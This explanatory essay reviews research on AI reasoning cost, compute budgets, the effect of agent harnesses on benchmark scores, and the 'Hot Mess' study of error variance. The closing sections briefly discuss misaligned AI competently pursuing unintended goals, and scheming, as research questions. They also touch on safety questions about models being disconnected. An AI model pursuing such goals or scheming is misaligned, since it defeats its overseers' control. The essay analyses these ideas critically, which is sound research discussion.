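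It can check one pair of variables at a time against all the trials, or it can take one trial at a time and strike out every pair that doesn't fit. The number of pairs grows from 3 with three variables to 120 with 16.

Hu and colleagues tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, and a non-reasoning counterpart of each, on 3,000 puzzles. Another language model labelled the method used in each answer, and it was right in 86 per cent of a sample that people had also labelled. The models mostly checked one pair at a time when there were very few variables, and shifted towards striking out pairs as the number grew. When the rule was XOR (the output is on if exactly one of the two variables is on), the DeepSeek models shifted less, and the Qwen models almost never struck out pairs.

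Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge in models without any reward for saving computation. They argue that striking out pairs is worth the effort when each trial removes many of them, and that XOR trials remove too few.

A change of method shows only that a model responds to the task. For the change to be resource-rational, the new method also has to give a better balance of accuracy and effort, and the experiment didn't measure this. The researchers could have instructed the same model to solve the same puzzles by each method, then compared its accuracy and the length of its answers. Their best statistical model, which uses the numbers of pairs and trials, also predicted the choice of method only modestly well, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16. (This measure is 0 when the predictors don't help at all.)

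The explanation for XOR is doubtful too. Suppose that 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial. Under AND, 28 of the 120 pairs remain if the output is on, and 92 remain if it is off. Under XOR, 64 remain if the output is on, and 56 remain if it is off. If every pair is equally likely to be the right one, an AND trial leaves about 77 pairs on average and an XOR trial leaves about 60, so XOR trials remove more pairs.

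AND makes the bookkeeping easier, because a trial with the output on rules out all eight variables that were off. An XOR trial never rules out a variable by itself. This could explain why models prefer to strike out pairs under AND, but it would not show that they choose the better method each time.

Hu and colleagues also overstate how hard the task is. They call it an NP problem and add that no known method solves it in polynomial time. But they give a limit of O(T × N²) steps for T trials and N variables, which is polynomial. Checking 120 pairs against ten trials takes at most 1,200 comparisons.

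DeepSeek-R1's answers got longer roughly in proportion to the number of variables and the number of trials. This might be a sensible use of effort, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead write more because attention tracks intermediate results poorly. The puzzles also had no stated budget. Models that adjust their method to one puzzle may still be bad at dividing a budget among six puzzles, so these results don't contradict the contests.

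### Too much effort on easy tasks

Researchers say a model is overthinking when it continues to reason after further reasoning has stopped being useful, meaning that the value of computation has fallen below zero. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Chen and colleagues, which found that extra reasoning can waste tokens and sometimes make answers worse.

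Coding agents can waste effort in a similar way by reading too much. In Yin and Feng's example, someone asks an agent to replace one email icon on a website with another that is already there. The agent may reread the icon library, browse the whole site and check its dependencies before it changes two lines. They measure the waste as

(C_act − C_min)/C_min

Here C_act is the agent's total effort, a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read, and C_min is the least effort that reliably completes the task. For the icon, C_min is 6.0. A policy that reads every file in the project has a C_act of 66.8, so it wastes 10.1 times the necessary effort.

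Yin and Feng propose that an agent should first estimate how much of the project a task involves, then make the smallest change likely to work, and look further only if a check fails. They tested this on 121 edits in a simulation that did not include a language model. It cut resource use by 85 per cent compared with a policy written to read everything, with no loss of success, and by 16 per cent compared with a policy that searched for the relevant files first.

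The simulation also assumes that an agent can always make an edit correctly once it has seen the right code. A real agent might avoid some mistakes by reading more widely. Even in the simulation, success fell from 100 to 85 per cent when the agent could not look further after a failed check, because it missed hidden dependencies in 18 tasks that looked simple.

The only test with a real model used GPT-4o, released in 2024. It made five edits to an open-source library of ten files, three times under each of three prompts. GPT-4o read much less than the simulated policy. Even when told to read everything first, it opened between one and four files on average, depending on the task. It used 18 per cent fewer tokens with the prompt based on Yin and Feng's method than with that instruction, and 4 per cent fewer than with a standard agent prompt. There was no clear difference on the two simplest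 edits, where we would expect the most waste. The test is too small to show whether current agents waste effort on easy tasks.

### Rational value risk

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, propose a measure that leaves the cost of computation out altogether. They argue that even if training has given a model the right values, it may fail to produce the answers that those values rank highest. They call the resulting loss rational value risk:

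risk = expected utility of a rational answer − expected utility of the model's answer

For mathematics and programming tasks, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a rational answer is assumed to be always correct. The risk is then the error rate. Qwen2.5-72B solved 11.5 per cent of the competition problems in the MathArena benchmark, so its risk was 0.885. GPT-5.5's risk on the same benchmark was 0.431.

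Conversations have no answer key, so Qian and He use a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in for a rational one and have language models judge the answers. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers on one benchmark, its risk was −0.002, which is zero within the margin of error. This shows only that the model rated its own answers about as highly as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, although zero risk is supposed to mean perfect rationality.

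Qian and He define a rational answer as the one a model would give with the best possible weights. In practice, they assume that those weights would get every mathematics problem right, however small the network, so their measure tests for perfect rationality. It can't separate irrationality from lack of ability, because a model that can't solve a problem within its limits gets the same score as one that could have solved it but stopped too early.

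Ignoring the computation used also makes longer reasoning look better than it may be. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small open model Tülu-3-8B had a risk of 0.858 with no reasoning, 0.152 with a reasoning length of 256 tokens and 0.123 with 2,048. By this measure, the longest reasoning is the most rational. But going from 256 to 2,048 tokens improves accuracy by only 0.029. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the model uses all 1,792 extra tokens, the increase is worthwhile only if the penalty per thousand tokens is less than about 0.016.

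### Training models to weigh the cost of reasoning

Developers can penalize long reasoning during training. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths trained models with a reward based on the value of computation. The reward increases with how much the reasoning helps the model reach the right answer, and decreases with the length of the reasoning.

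The best length of reasoning depends on the size of the penalty, as with the agent that should stop after three steps when the penalty is 0.1 but after four when it is 0.05. A developer who uses one penalty for everyone will therefore train a model that reasons too little for some users and too much for others. A model that stops early has a bad program for a user who would gladly accept longer reasoning, even if it does exactly what its training rewarded.

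Later methods adjust the amount of reasoning to the problem. Wang and colleagues list several that do this within a single problem, including AdaCoT (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason only when a problem requires it. Yin and Feng describe Ares (2026), which chooses how much reasoning to use at each step of an agent's work. Ares reportedly uses up to 52.7 per cent fewer reasoning tokens with similar success.

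These methods don't divide one budget among several problems. According to Wang and colleagues, a method called CLEAR (2026) does, by using a separate model to estimate what each problem is worth and setting a price on tokens. In the example with 10 units, a price of 0.1 per unit gives the problem that takes 2 units a net value of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the one that takes 3 a net value of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The one that takes 8 has a net value of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the model should skip it. At a price of zero, all three would look worthwhile and the model would run out of units. Any price between about 0.06 and 0.27 per unit picks the best two.

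Putting a value on the budget only helps if the model's estimates are good. If the model wrongly thought it had a 90 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, that problem would seem to be worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the model might spend most of its budget there. In a real contest, a model would have to make these estimates from the wording of the problems and its progress so far. Wang and colleagues suggest training models to decide when to continue, switch or stop, but haven't tried it yet.

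## How does the computing budget change a capability score?

Russell and Subramanian's V(l, M, E) is the value of program l on machine M in environment E, and the same program can have a different value on another machine. A capability score similarly depends on the model, the harness and the budget, as well as the benchmark's tasks and marking rule. Published scores often come with only the model's name, a practice that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticises.

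Suppose system X solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks with a budget of $1 a task and 45 per cent with $100. System Y solves 20 per cent with $1 and 70 per cent with $100. If each score rises by a fixed amount whenever the budget grows tenfold, X gains 2.5 points each time and Y gains 25, so their response curves cross at just under $8. X would therefore score higher than Y in a test at $5 a task but lower in one at $10.

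Which system is better for a customer depends on what a solved task is worth. If a solved task is worth v dollars and an unsolved task is worth nothing, X at $1 nets 0.4v − 1 dollars and Y at $100 nets 0.7v − 100 dollars. Y at $100 is the better choice only if v is more than 330.

### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Players discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and score higher if they need fewer actions. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

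| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | **62.7%** | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

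The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. A bigger budget can't explain this gap, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting.

The harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it compacts long histories by replacing older text with a summary. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again, so its effective computational limit is lower even if it generates more tokens.

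OpenAI had complained in July about the settings in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in that harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3 per cent and generated about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the interface that provides these settings, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with it.

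ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and provides all the information needed to solve each game. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. On this view, bad notes count against the model, since different weights might have produced better ones. Someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's interface will learn more from the other score. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

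Without the labels, readers can easily compare the wrong numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The improvement on that harness is still very large, but much of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

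### How much does a harness usually matter?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. Few harness changes have effects this large. Scores can also change when the same system is run twice, so *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared changes of harness with plain reruns. On the larger of its task sets, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses with the same model were within 5 points. On a smaller, harder set, one harness led another by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but which harness scored higher depended on the model.

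*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found an even smaller effect from the harness. Each harness moved the average score across models by at most 0.7 points, while the models' own averages spanned 27.2 points.

Harnesses probably matter most when one of them withholds something the model needs. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on conduct rules in banking, using five harnesses. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first, with 93.6 per cent of cases correct, when the harness included a reviewer, but last, with 82.1 per cent, when it could reach the rules only through a search tool. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

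A faulty connection between a harness and a benchmark can affect the score more than the harness's design does. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

### More tokens, more solved tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. With the security firm Irregular, it gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's own tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million to 40 million tokens adds 20, but adding another 20 requires raising the budget to 640 million. The models solved about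 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why the rise is so steady. Across 289 software and security tasks, models used more tokens on those that take skilled people longer, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Each doubling of the human time multiplied the tokens by roughly 1.6 to 2. A fixed token cap therefore puts the longest tasks out of reach first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Caps also affect time horizons, which express capability as a length of human working time.

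Larger token budgets raise scores more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 larger budgets on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain over the score at the largest budget in common use. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

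| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
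| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rise nearly as much on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath. The TerminalBench gain looks small only because its budget grew by just over a third. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain, since the test used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

These gains also depend on a generous marking rule. Models could submit many answers, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any was right. A curve drawn this way can't fall, even if a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each one was right, but only 9.3 without it.

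The same number of tokens can also produce different scores depending on how the evaluator divides them. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 41.7 per cent of the questions on average, while ten shorter runs solved 60.6 per cent, counting a question as solved if at least one run got it right. On FrontierMath the figures were 62.5 and 65.3 per cent, and three of the newer models did better with one long run. The ten-run scores are useful in practice only if someone can tell which of the ten answers is right.

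### Two Erdős problems or five?

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose 68 of them for the research organisation Epoch AI, picking ones he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, which ends after $300 or 72 hours of working time.

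A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent), and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different harness settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
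|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI says five is not a benchmark score, because the budgets, settings and numbers of attempts varied. The count also includes any problem solved in at least one attempt. If the success rates in the table are right, one attempt at each problem with a large enough budget would solve 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.33 + 0.33, or about 3.2 problems on average. So the larger budget accounts for only part of the difference between two and five, and repeated attempts account for the rest.

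An accounting accident in one run shows the effect of the spending cap alone. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged for each token at GPT-5.6 Sol's price, about half of Astra's actual price. Failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 before they stopped. Astra also disproved problem 1 during this run, at a cost of $405, but Epoch AI did not count it. The same run would score two with a $300 cap and three with a $500 cap.

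Even the corrected score is not exactly what a $300 budget would have produced. A tool showed Astra how much money it had left, but the figure was still about $140 when Astra had actually spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that Astra might have worked differently if it had known the true amount.

### Why failure at one budget does not show inability

If Epoch AI had stopped the attempt on problem 1 at $300, it would have recorded a failure. A failure shows only that a particular model, in a particular harness, did not finish one attempt within a given budget.

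A system can also fail through bad luck. Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts. If its true success rate was one in three, a single attempt would fail two times out of three. Five failures in a row are stronger evidence that a system can't solve a problem, but a system with a 45 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would still fail all five about one time in twenty.

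A model may also fail on an Erdős problem because it finds a correct argument but runs out of money before it has written the argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The Lean version had to build up a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite.

Some of the 68 problems that no model solved in the benchmark run are solvable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of them as solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. This doesn't show that the tested version of Astra would have solved the problems with more money. Its 172 completed attempts at 56 of the problems it never solved are evidence that those problems were hard for it at the budgets tried.

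To judge whether a larger budget might help, evaluators can look at the end of the response curve. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

If the last doubling of the computing budget raises a score from 58 to 61 per cent, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and the final score is probably well below what the system could reach. A slope below 1 point per tenfold increase is treated as weak growth. A flat curve may reflect a limit in the model, but a cap on turns or a harness that loses old information can also flatten it.

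A claim that a system can or can't do a task should specify a computing budget. Success with an unlimited budget doesn't show that a system is capable, because even a simple program that generates every possible string of symbols and checks each one in Lean would eventually find any proof that exists.

### What higher scores cost

Cost-controlled evaluation compares systems by both score and cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued early on that agents should be evaluated this way, and it pointed out that users can mix systems. With the invented systems above, a user could send one task in six to Y at $100 and the rest to X at $1, which would solve 45 per cent of tasks at an average of $17.50 a task. X alone needs $100 a task to solve as many, so the mix is a better choice than X at that budget.

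Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On one benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 30 per cent, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. In most comparisons between reasoning settings, the higher setting lowered accuracy, so more computation does not always improve a score.

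Costs also affect how we should interpret progress over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and generated more reasoning tokens. Both can happen at once if, for example, tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly higher record score takes a hundred times as much computation, so that setting the record costs ten times as much.

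On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about half of the measured improvement was associated with higher spending. This estimate uses models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Controlling for price did not change the trend among the seven models that set records for score alone, but seven models are too few for a firm conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues had so little data on software engineering that even the fall in prices is uncertain there.

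### Equal budgets and generous budgets

Evaluators can defend either of two policies, as long as they use each for the right purpose.

Equal budgets suit comparisons between systems. Epoch AI's limit of $300 per problem and ARC Prize's Standard harness serve this purpose. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to track progress in cyber capabilities, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps the cap so that results remain comparable. In terms of bounded optimality, equal budgets hold the machine roughly constant, so the comparison is between programs.

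Budgets that are equal in one unit may be unequal in another. At $300 a problem, Astra gets about half as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol. Prices also change, so *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for scientific research agents, calculates all costs from one frozen price list. Using the same harness for every model can also favor some models over others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of models were across different harnesses. Agreement was high on a benchmark about reproducing research papers (0.85) and low on one about using websites (0.15, with a wide margin of error). The paper recommends testing models in several harnesses if the aim is to judge the models themselves.

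Large computing budgets are best for measuring the most a system could do. This maximum matters for safety because a well-funded attacker won't stop at an evaluator's usual cap. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. When it raised the cap to 50 million tokens for some tests, it found that models could do much more than they had under the lower cap. Even a test with a large budget gives only a lower bound on ability, because a better harness or a still larger budget might raise the score.

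The same organisation can follow both policies if it keeps the results separate. Epoch AI did this with the Erdős problems. For a separate set of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a standard test of four runs with a million output tokens each. It also describes plans to experiment with techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models across a wide range of matched budgets. For systems X and Y, that would show the rankings at both $1 and $100.

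### What a report must state

"GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" is true but leaves out the harness, the reasoning setting and the cost. To make a score interpretable, a report has to state:

- the exact model version and reasoning setting, and the set of tasks
- the harness, including its tools, its instructions and what the model can remember between steps
- the budget per attempt and its unit, including whether a token limit covers input and reasoning tokens
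- any other limits, such as a time limit or a maximum number of turns, and what the model knew about them
- the number of attempts per task, any feedback between them, and the rule for combining them into one score
- the amount actually spent, with the prices and their date
- the scores at several budgets, and how much they vary between repeated runs
- how the unsuccessful runs ended

How runs ended can show whether the token budget affected the score. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, 34.5 per cent of TerminalBench runs used up their token budget. No HealthBench runs did, and all of them ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. A larger budget might well have raised the TerminalBench scores, but it could not have helped the HealthBench runs unless something also made the model try a different answer.

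## Do errors become more random as tasks get harder?

If a model gets a question wrong, a second run may produce the right answer, a different wrong answer or the same mistake again. Running the question thirty times usually shows which to expect. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this method to measure how much of a model's error varies between runs. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Errors varied more on tasks where models reasoned for longer, and the paper concludes that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence about reasoning length is fairly strong, but it doesn't support much of the conclusion about goals.

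### Bias and variance

Statisticians split average squared error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of individual answers from their own average:

error = bias² + variance

Usually they estimate the two parts by training a model many times on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead take one trained model and run it many times on the same question. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

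error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, they add up the variances and the errors before dividing, so questions with large errors count for more.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write answer A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and answer B as (0, 1, 0, 0), so the squared error for choosing B is 1² + 1² = 2, and it is the same for C and D. A model that guesses evenly at random is wrong three-quarters of the time, so its average squared error is 1.5. Its average answer is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which gives a bias² of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The other 0.75 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5.

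| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, other answers spread evenly | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Reports a 25% probability for every option, every time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

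The two most accurate models have the highest error-incoherence. One of them always makes the same mistake when it is wrong but still scores 0.9, because switching between the right answer and the wrong one counts as variance. If a model only ever gives one wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A high score therefore means that the model would often have been right on another run, not that its mistakes differ from each other.

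This is easiest to see with software tests, which a program either passes or fails. If we pick a failed test at random from a model's runs on one task, the error-incoherence is the chance that a new run would pass it. Suppose a task has two tests, and the model's code passes one 80 per cent of the time and never passes the other. One failure in six comes from the first test, so the error-incoherence is one-sixth of 0.8, or about 0.13.

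The score also depends on how researchers collect the answers. The last model in the table has no more information than the random guesser, but it scores 0 because it reports its uncertainty the same way every time. For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main measure uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared errors. The random guesser would score about 0.93 on that measure, given the small constant that the paper adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Scores on the two measures aren't comparable, though the paper reports similar trends on both.

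### What the experiments measured

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models that were current in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. They collected at least 30 answers per question.

The multiple-choice questions came from the science benchmark GPQA and from MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The models answered each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, three times per set. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples as well as chance. For the main results, Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models gave a probability for each option, so they could express doubt without changing their answer.

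For coding, the models attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified thirty times, and the researchers recorded which software tests the code passed. They also asked the models safety questions, such as ones about being disconnected. Some questions were multiple choice, and others were open-ended. For the open-ended questions, the researchers converted the answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the spread. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every run, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

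Finally, they trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. These transformers always chose the most likely token, so they took the same steps every time from the same starting point. The variance comes from using 4,096 different starting points, so this experiment is much less relevant to whether a model contradicts itself on a second attempt.

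### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

When the researchers grouped questions by average reasoning length, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. This held for science questions, coding and the synthetic optimiser. For the last two, they measured length by the number of actions or steps. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at each length, although the larger ones were more accurate. On coding tasks, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest but rose most steeply.

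The multiple-choice safety results are weaker evidence because the paper leaves out the sets of questions that showed no noticeable trend. It plots every set for the open-ended versions, and in most of them the answers vary more when the reasoning is longer.

Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so questions with long reasoning were harder for these models, but not necessarily for people. GPQA includes human difficulty ratings, and the average reasoning length was about the same for the three hardest categories.

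More mistakes on harder tasks don't have to mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the result is obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but in the table, going from 90 per cent accuracy to random guessing lowers error-incoherence from 0.93 to 0.5. The share rises with difficulty only if the errors on easy tasks come mostly from a few questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, while the errors on hard tasks come from many questions that it sometimes gets right.

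Mistakes in the answer key could produce this pattern. Suppose 2 per cent of both the easy and the hard questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and the model consistently gives the true answer to them. On the remaining questions, it is right 99 per cent of the time if they are easy and 70 per cent if they are hard, and whenever it misses a given question it gives the same wrong answer. Error-incoherence would then be 0.33 for the easy group and 0.66 for the hard group. With a perfect answer key it would be 0.99 and 0.7, so the trend would reverse. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that the keys contain no mistakes. We don't know how much of their result depends on this assumption, but mistakes in the key can't affect the result for the synthetic optimiser, whose target is known exactly.

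### Is length the cause?

Hägele and colleagues also compared short and long runs of the same question, because grouping different questions by length can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. They split the runs of each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the runs of each coding task at the median number of actions. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was almost the same.

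This can happen because different patterns of answers can give the same average accuracy. Suppose that in its short runs a model always gets one question right and always gives the same wrong answer to another. Its accuracy is 50 per cent and its error-incoherence is 0. If in its long runs it gets each question right half the time and repeats a single wrong answer to that question the rest of the time, its accuracy is still 50 per cent, but its error-incoherence is 0.5.

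This comparison is a good answer to the objection that hard questions explain everything, and a faulty answer key would affect both halves equally. The answer is only partial, because the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. The difference would then reflect the questions more than the models. A run may also get longer because the model has reached a surprising intermediate result, which could by itself lead to an unusual answer.

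When Hägele and colleagues deliberately raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made errors inconsistent, error-incoherence should have risen. So an unusually long run seems to be a sign that the answer might change on another run, rather than the cause of the change.

The paper suggests that larger budgets help because models have more room to correct their mistakes. To test this, the researchers counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, since models often write this before they reconsider a step. They found no clear relationship between the word's frequency and error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use went with higher error-incoherence.

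### Mixed results on model size

The results on model size are much less clear. Larger models generally have less bias and less variance, so whether error-incoherence rises or falls depends on which shrinks faster. For example, if bias² falls from 0.3 to 0.03 while variance falls from 0.1 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.4 to 0.08, but error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to about 0.63.

On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest group of questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, but the researchers call this trend noisy. They found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models. Meta's Llama 3 models showed no such rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

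The abstract of Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, calls this selective, because in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's co-authors replied under the post that incoherence increases robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings in the main comparison.

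One of those two settings is the synthetic optimiser. The other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the survey covered behaviour in general, not errors, and eleven people's impressions are weak evidence about either. Neither setting involves repeated runs of a language model on the same question. On the evidence from language models, RobertM is right that the abstract gives the wrong emphasis. In the reply, the same author also describes the overall relationship as complex, and Hägele and colleagues call it inconsistent in their revised blog post.

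### A misleading name

The original version of the paper called its measure "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent person is confused or works against their own aims. RobertM objects that the paper switches between this meaning and the technical one. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A model with a tiny error can also be almost completely incoherent if most of that error is variance.

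One author largely accepted this criticism, replying under the post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The author also mentioned two other kinds of coherence that the experiments didn't measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single run are related. Error-incoherence also doesn't measure whether a system's beliefs are consistent with each other. A model could give the same contradictory pair of forecasts on every run and still have an error-incoherence of 0.

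The researchers then changed the term to "error-incoherence" and revised their blog post. One of them apologised for the post, which they had written much more hastily than the paper.

### From wrong answers to wrong goals

The paper compares bias to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would keep producing the same kind of bad result, which would count as bias. The paper argues that if errors on long tasks are mostly variance, future systems are less likely to fail in this way.

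A commenter who defended the research argued that a system very good at pursuing the wrong goal should pick the action that best serves that goal, and would choose at random only if random choice did at least as well. Many inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. But the same commenter called the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable systems will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

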